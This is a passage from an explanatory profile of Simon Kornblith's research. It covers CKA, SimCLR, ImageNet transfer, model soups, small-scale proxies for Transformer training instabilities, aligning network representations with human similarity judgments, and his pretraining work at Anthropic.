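Even a sound score can be hard to interpret. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) substituted known artificial networks for the brain and tested whether CKA could identify them. The correct design always scored highest, but some wrong ones came close, and real recordings would add noise. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) objects that a CKA value has no intuitive meaning. It instead proposes connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and testing how well the combination works.

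CKA scores also depend on how they are calculated. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that variants of CKA give different scores on the same data. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA was stable with samples of 10,000 images, while a version that focuses on close neighbours still varied slightly more with 30,000. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the variant, the number of images and the score of a shuffled control.

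Even so, researchers continue to use CKA. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, list it among the most widely used measures for comparing networks. *POUR* (2025) uses it to measure how far a network's representations change in machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained network forget particular data. *MIPIC* (2026) uses it in work on nested embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose first part can be used alone as a shorter embedding.

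### SimCLR

Most image networks of the late 2010s learned from photographs that people had labelled. Labelling is slow, and unlabelled images are plentiful. Ting Chen, Kornblith, Norouzi and Hinton developed SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two altered copies of the same image similar representations and to give different images dissimilar ones.

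Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, describe the procedure. The program takes a batch of N images and makes two copies of each, cropping them at random, distorting their colours and blurring them. An encoder, usually a ResNet, turns each copy into a list of numbers h. A small second network, the projection head, turns h into a shorter list z. For two copies i and j of the same image, the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

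ℓ(i,j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ,zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ,zₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two lists and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from distant ones. The sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. With 4,096 images, each copy has one partner and 8,190 others to be distinguished from. If its similarity is 0.9 to the partner and 0.1 to each of the others, with τ at 0.1, the loss is about 1.3. Lowering the other similarities to 0 brings it down to 0.7.

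Almost every part of SimCLR had appeared in earlier work, as the group acknowledged. Much of the paper's value lies in its experiments on which parts matter. Colour distortion was essential alongside cropping. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without colour distortion the network can match them by colour and learn little about their contents. Stronger distortion helped SimCLR but slightly hurt networks trained with labels.

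After training, the user discards the projection head and keeps its input, h, which gave accuracies more than 10 percentage points higher than its output, z. The loss favors a z that leaves out whatever differs between altered copies of an image, even if a later task might need it. When the group added rotation to the alterations, a small classifier using h identified which of four rotations had been applied with 67.6 percent accuracy. Using z, its accuracy was 25.6 percent, about the same as guessing.

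The group measured what the encoder had learned on ImageNet by freezing it and training a linear classifier on top with labels. A standard ResNet-50 reached 69.3 percent accuracy, against 63.8 percent for the best earlier method with the same network. A version four times as wide reached 76.5 percent, matching a standard ResNet-50 trained entirely with labels, though it had about 15 times as many parameters. The advantage was greatest when labels were scarce. With labels for 1 percent of the images, the standard network had the right class among its top five predictions 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 48.4 percent for one trained on those labels alone. The wide version reached 85.8 percent.

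Larger vision models such as DINOv2 have since replaced SimCLR. According to Lu and colleagues, these larger models are usually trained on around a billion images or more.

### Do better ImageNet models transfer better?

The SimCLR group also tested their encoder on twelve other image datasets. Kornblith had put that set of tests together during his Google residency for a study with Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le. Computer vision researchers had spent years competing for higher accuracy on ImageNet, assuming that a better ImageNet network would also be better at other tasks, but nobody had tested this systematically.

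In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), Kornblith, Shlens and Le tested 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6 to 80.8 percent, on twelve datasets. The datasets included food, birds, cars, textures and scenes, and each had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. For each dataset, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each network's frozen ImageNet features, fine-tuned the whole network (trained it further on the new task), and trained the same design from scratch.

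ImageNet accuracy predicted average accuracy on the new tasks almost perfectly with frozen features (r = 0.99) and with fine-tuning (r = 0.96). For networks trained from scratch on those tasks, the correlation was 0.55. These correlations use each network's average accuracy over the twelve datasets, which hides much of the variation between datasets.

The first exception was that the correlation for frozen features was weak and not statistically significant when the group used publicly available copies of the networks. The cause was a set of training choices, including label smoothing and dropout, meant to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but their effect on frozen features was about as large as the difference between the best and worst networks in the study. The correlation was strong only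 after the group retrained all the networks with the same settings.

ImageNet training was also little help in telling apart models of cars and aircraft. On cars, the best network reached 93.3 percent accuracy after fine-tuning and 92.7 percent when trained from scratch; on aircraft, the figures were 89.0 and 88.8 percent. ImageNet has more pictures of cars than the car dataset does, but it sorts them into only 10 broad classes, while the car dataset has 196 makes and models. Still, across the datasets, fine-tuned networks got close to their best accuracy about 17 times faster than networks trained from scratch.

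Kornblith later returned to the question in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023), which tested networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57 to 83 percent on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in camera-trap photographs and classifying satellite images. On several of these datasets, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results. The earlier correlation may therefore be partly due to the choice of tests, since many standard benchmarks, like ImageNet itself, consist of photographs gathered from the web.

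## Large models, human similarity judgments and the move to Anthropic

By 2022, computer vision researchers commonly took a large network that others had pretrained on broad data and fine-tuned it for their own task. Kornblith's study of ImageNet transfer had measured how well this works. He later worked on two projects with Mitchell Wortsman, who was at the University of Washington when their collaboration began. The first aimed to improve the results of fine-tuning, and the second to keep the training of large models stable.

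### Model soups

Fine-tuning a network requires choosing several settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Researchers usually fine-tune many copies with different settings and keep only the one that does best on held-out images. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the copies' weights instead. If a given weight is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in three copies, it is 0.3 in the averaged network, or soup. The soup is the same size as the original network, so it takes no more computation to run than any one copy. An ensemble, the older way to combine networks, averages their outputs, which requires running all of them.

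This is surprising because averaging the weights of two networks that learned ImageNet from scratch, seeing the images in different orders, can give a network no better than random guessing, even if both started from the same weights. Averaging can work for fine-tuned copies because they all start from one pretrained network and often end up in the same basin, a region of possible weights where the error is low throughout. Two copies may be on opposite sides of the basin, with their average nearer the bottom, where the error is lowest.

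Some copies end up outside the basin, especially those trained with a high learning rate, and including them can make a plain average less accurate. To avoid this, the group's main recipe, the greedy soup, ranks the copies by accuracy on held-out images and starts with the best. It then tries adding each of the others in turn, and keeps a copy only if the soup's accuracy on those images does not fall. The soup therefore can't do worse than the best copy on the held-out images.

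The group fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The best copy reached 80.38 percent on ImageNet, the plain average of all 72 reached 79.97, and a greedy soup of five copies reached 81.03. On five test sets of unusual images, such as sketches, the plain average did best, with 51.45 percent against 47.83 for the best copy. With a much larger vision transformer, the greedy recipe kept 14 of 58 copies and reached 90.94 percent on ImageNet, a record at the time, against 90.72 for the copy that the usual method would have picked. The gain of 0.22 points is small, but it requires no training beyond the search that researchers already do.

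Wortsman and colleagues also worked out when a soup should match an ensemble. For two copies mixed in proportions α and 1 − α, they derived the approximation

loss(soup) − loss(ensemble) ≈ ½ α(1 − α) × (−C + β²V)

where C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the copies, V measures how much the copies' outputs differ, and β adjusts the soup's confidence. In a basin the loss curves upwards, so C is positive and favours the soup. V favours the ensemble, but it is small when the copies give similar outputs or the soup is confident in its predictions. The approximation tracked the measured differences well once the group left out the highest learning rate.

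Model soups brought smaller gains on ImageNet for a network that had learned from a larger set of labelled images instead of captions. With the language model BERT, the soup did no better than the best copy on two of four text tasks. Unlike ensembles, soups do not improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

Teams training large Transformers had reported runs that slowed down or failed with settings that had worked in smaller models. Few researchers had the resources to repeat such runs to find out why. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) produced two of these problems in small language models by raising the learning rate. Kornblith was one of 16 authors, all at Google DeepMind.

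One failure starts in the attention layers, where each word piece draws on information from others. The layer computes a query q for one piece and a key k for another, each a list of d numbers, and scores the pair as q·k/√d. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the scores grow too large, almost all the weight goes to a single word piece and training fails, as another Google team had seen in a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Doubling both the queries and the keys quadruples the scores, which may be why the scores grow so fast.

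That team's remedy, qk-layernorm, rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them. It worked equally well in the small models. Without it, the highest usable learning rate fell as models grew. The group used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, which is very high.

The other failure occurs in the output, where the model gives each possible next word piece a score yᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(yᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the exponentials. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the usual loss does not stop the scores from drifting down together. In one model with 2.4 million parameters, they became very negative towards the end of training. The remedy, z-loss, adds 0.0001 × (log Z)² to the loss, which keeps Z close to 1. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a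 model's weights, also prevented the problem in the larger models.

To compare remedies, the group trained each model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and averaged how far the final losses exceeded the best one. A longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually at the start, made models less sensitive to the choice of learning rate. Larger models were still more sensitive than smaller ones even with qk-layernorm, and adding layers increased sensitivity faster than widening them did.

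The group also tried to predict a training failure in advance. In their runs, training had failed whenever the largest attention score exceeded about 10,000. They fitted a curve to the scores of smaller models, and at a learning rate of 0.01 it crossed that level at the next size up. They then trained a model of that size, with 4.8 billion parameters and no qk-layernorm, and it failed as predicted. The curve also came close to the model's actual score, though this was only one prediction.

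The same approach revealed a less familiar problem with AdamW, a standard training algorithm. AdamW divides a running average of the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight, by a measure of the gradient's usual size plus a tiny constant, ε. In the largest models at high learning rates, the gradients had shrunk to about the size of ε, so the updates became too small. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the 4.8-billion-parameter model. The study covers slow failures like this one but not sudden spikes in the loss, which have other causes.

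### Judging similarity as people do

After using CKA to compare neural networks with one another, Kornblith began comparing them with people, working with Lukas Muttenthaler, a machine learning researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, and others. In their papers, "alignment" means that two systems have similar representations. This differs from alignment in the sense of an AI system pursuing what people intend, since a system could represent the world much as people do and still act against their wishes.

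Researchers can't observe a person's mental representations directly, so they infer them from the person's choices. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The choice is easy with a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. To test a neural network, researchers find the two pictures whose representations in the network are most similar and count the third as its choice. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. Because people disagree, even a perfect model could match only about 67 percent of the choices in THINGS, a public collection of such judgments about 1,854 objects.

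*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tested a wide range of image networks on this task. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly predicted agreement with people (r = 0.10), though Kornblith's earlier study had found that the same accuracy predicted performance on new tasks almost perfectly. A network's training data and objective mattered much more than its size and design, which made little difference. The networks represented food and animals well but sports equipment and royal objects poorly.

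A likely reason is that the usual training objectives mostly constrain which images are close together. SimCLR's loss, for example, pushes unrelated images apart, but once a group of images is far from everything else, its exact position hardly affects the loss. A network can therefore place images of trees close together without placing them near images of flowers.

The 2022 study had found that a linear transformation, which stretches and mixes a network's features, could bring its choices much closer to people's. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, asked whether this also makes the network more useful. A transformation that aimed only at matching people damaged the fine structure. The group's alternative, gLocal, minimises

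(1 − α) × (mismatch with people's choices) + α × (change in which images are close together) + λ × (distance from a plain rescaling)

Here α sets the balance between human judgments and the network's original fine structure, and λ penalises transformations that do much more than rescale the features. The results for one version of CLIP were:

| Measure | Original | Matched to people only | gLocal |
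|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Images that kept their nearest neighbour | – | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy after five examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Spotting images that don't belong (100 is perfect) | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |

gLocal gained nearly all the agreement with people and kept most of the local structure. It helped most when the task used broad categories and the test included kinds of object missing from the examples. A transformation fitted to deliberately wrong choices either changed nothing or made performance much worse, so the content of the human judgments mattered. But gLocal did not consistently help networks trained only on ImageNet, perhaps because they hadn't learned the concepts people use to organise objects.

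### The *Nature* study

A linear transformation can only rearrange what a network already represents. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) changed the networks' own weights. This takes far more data than people can easily provide, so the group used a large model to imitate them:

1. They fitted a linear transformation to the features of SigLIP, a large network trained on images and text, so that it matched both people's choices on THINGS and how uncertain people were. Its agreement rose from 44.24 to 61.7 percent, and it became the teacher.
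2. They used the teacher to sort ImageNet's images into 500 clusters, then drew ten million sets of three, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each set, the teacher gave a probability for each possible odd one out.
4. They fine-tuned other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

To test the students, the group collected new judgments from 473 people on sets of three pictures. The pictures in a set came from three broadly different categories, from a single category, or from two categories, with two pictures from one and the third from the other. The table shows the percentage of sets on which each network agreed with the majority of people.

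| Pictures | Before | After | One person against the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| One category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The students could score above the human figure because they only had to predict the most common answer, which individual people often don't give. They still fell short of that figure on distinctions within one category. They improved most on distinctions across different categories, as the group had predicted. In one network, for instance, lizards were originally close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but moved closer to other animals after fine-tuning.

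Fine-tuning also made the students' uncertainty more human. On the sets with three different categories, its correlations with how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5. Two general-purpose models of that time, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better original networks and clearly worse than the students.

The networks also improved on ordinary image tasks. Given one labelled example per class, they did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, every network improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The experiments support the claim that the networks became more reliable at classifying images, which is narrower than the claim in Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) that the work was a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems". Muttenthaler and colleagues cautioned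 that human judgments contain mistakes and may vary between cultures, so matching them perfectly may not be desirable.

Kornblith had been at Anthropic for about two years when the paper came out. According to the list of contributions in the 2024 preprint of the same title, Muttenthaler started and led the project, while Kornblith contributed to methodology, resources, validation, editing and supervision.

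### Similarity beyond one dataset

Kornblith, Muttenthaler and Laure Ciernik, also in Berlin, were among the researchers who tested the popular Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve, whatever their training data and objectives. However, researchers usually measure similarity between networks on one dataset at a time, and two networks might represent raccoons alike but sunflowers differently.

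*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* computed CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, then tested whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The average correlation was 0.76, so the ranking of pairs carried over fairly well, though the scores themselves varied. The ranking was most consistent for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent for comparisons between models trained with labels and models trained on images with text. A model's training objective mattered more than its architecture and size.

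On datasets with a narrow subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, but on ImageNet many accurate models had very different ones. This counts against the hypothesis as a general rule. The evidence about objectives is less clear. Only the models trained on images with text had used the very largest datasets, so the effects of objective and training data are hard to separate.

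*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common framework for such studies. The paper, which has more than thirty authors including Kornblith, argued that cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers were duplicating one another's work because they lacked a shared language. The framework separates three aims: measuring how similar two systems' representations are, as with CKA; bridging two systems by mapping their representations into a shared space, as neuroscientists do to combine brain scans from different people; and increasing the similarity by changing one of the systems, as gLocal does.

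The review also cites evidence that making a model more human-like doesn't always make it more useful. Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths found that models highly aligned with humans and models highly misaligned with them could both learn well from a few examples, while those in between did worse.

### Pretraining at Anthropic

According to his CV, Kornblith moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in September 2023, the month the paper on training instabilities appeared. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation of which he is an associate fellow, lists his department as Pretraining and says in an undated profile that he leads a team developing new architectures and algorithms to improve Claude. The profile does not place him in Anthropic's interpretability group, which studies how models work inside. Of the papers described here, the one on instabilities is the closest to his present work.

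According to the profile, he now thinks researchers must understand artificial neural networks before they can understand the brain. Artificial networks avoid the difficulties of biological experiments, but explaining how they produce intelligent behaviour is still hard. The profile does not discuss AI risk.

It is uncertain how much of what researchers learn about networks will apply to brains. In the 2022 similarity study, networks that were better at recognising images were not much better at matching people's similarity judgments, which gives some reason for caution.

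He also regards large language models as analytical tools, because their coding and research abilities are improving quickly. The profile gives no examples, but much of his earlier research depended on analysis software he wrote himself, and a capable model could now do some of that work.
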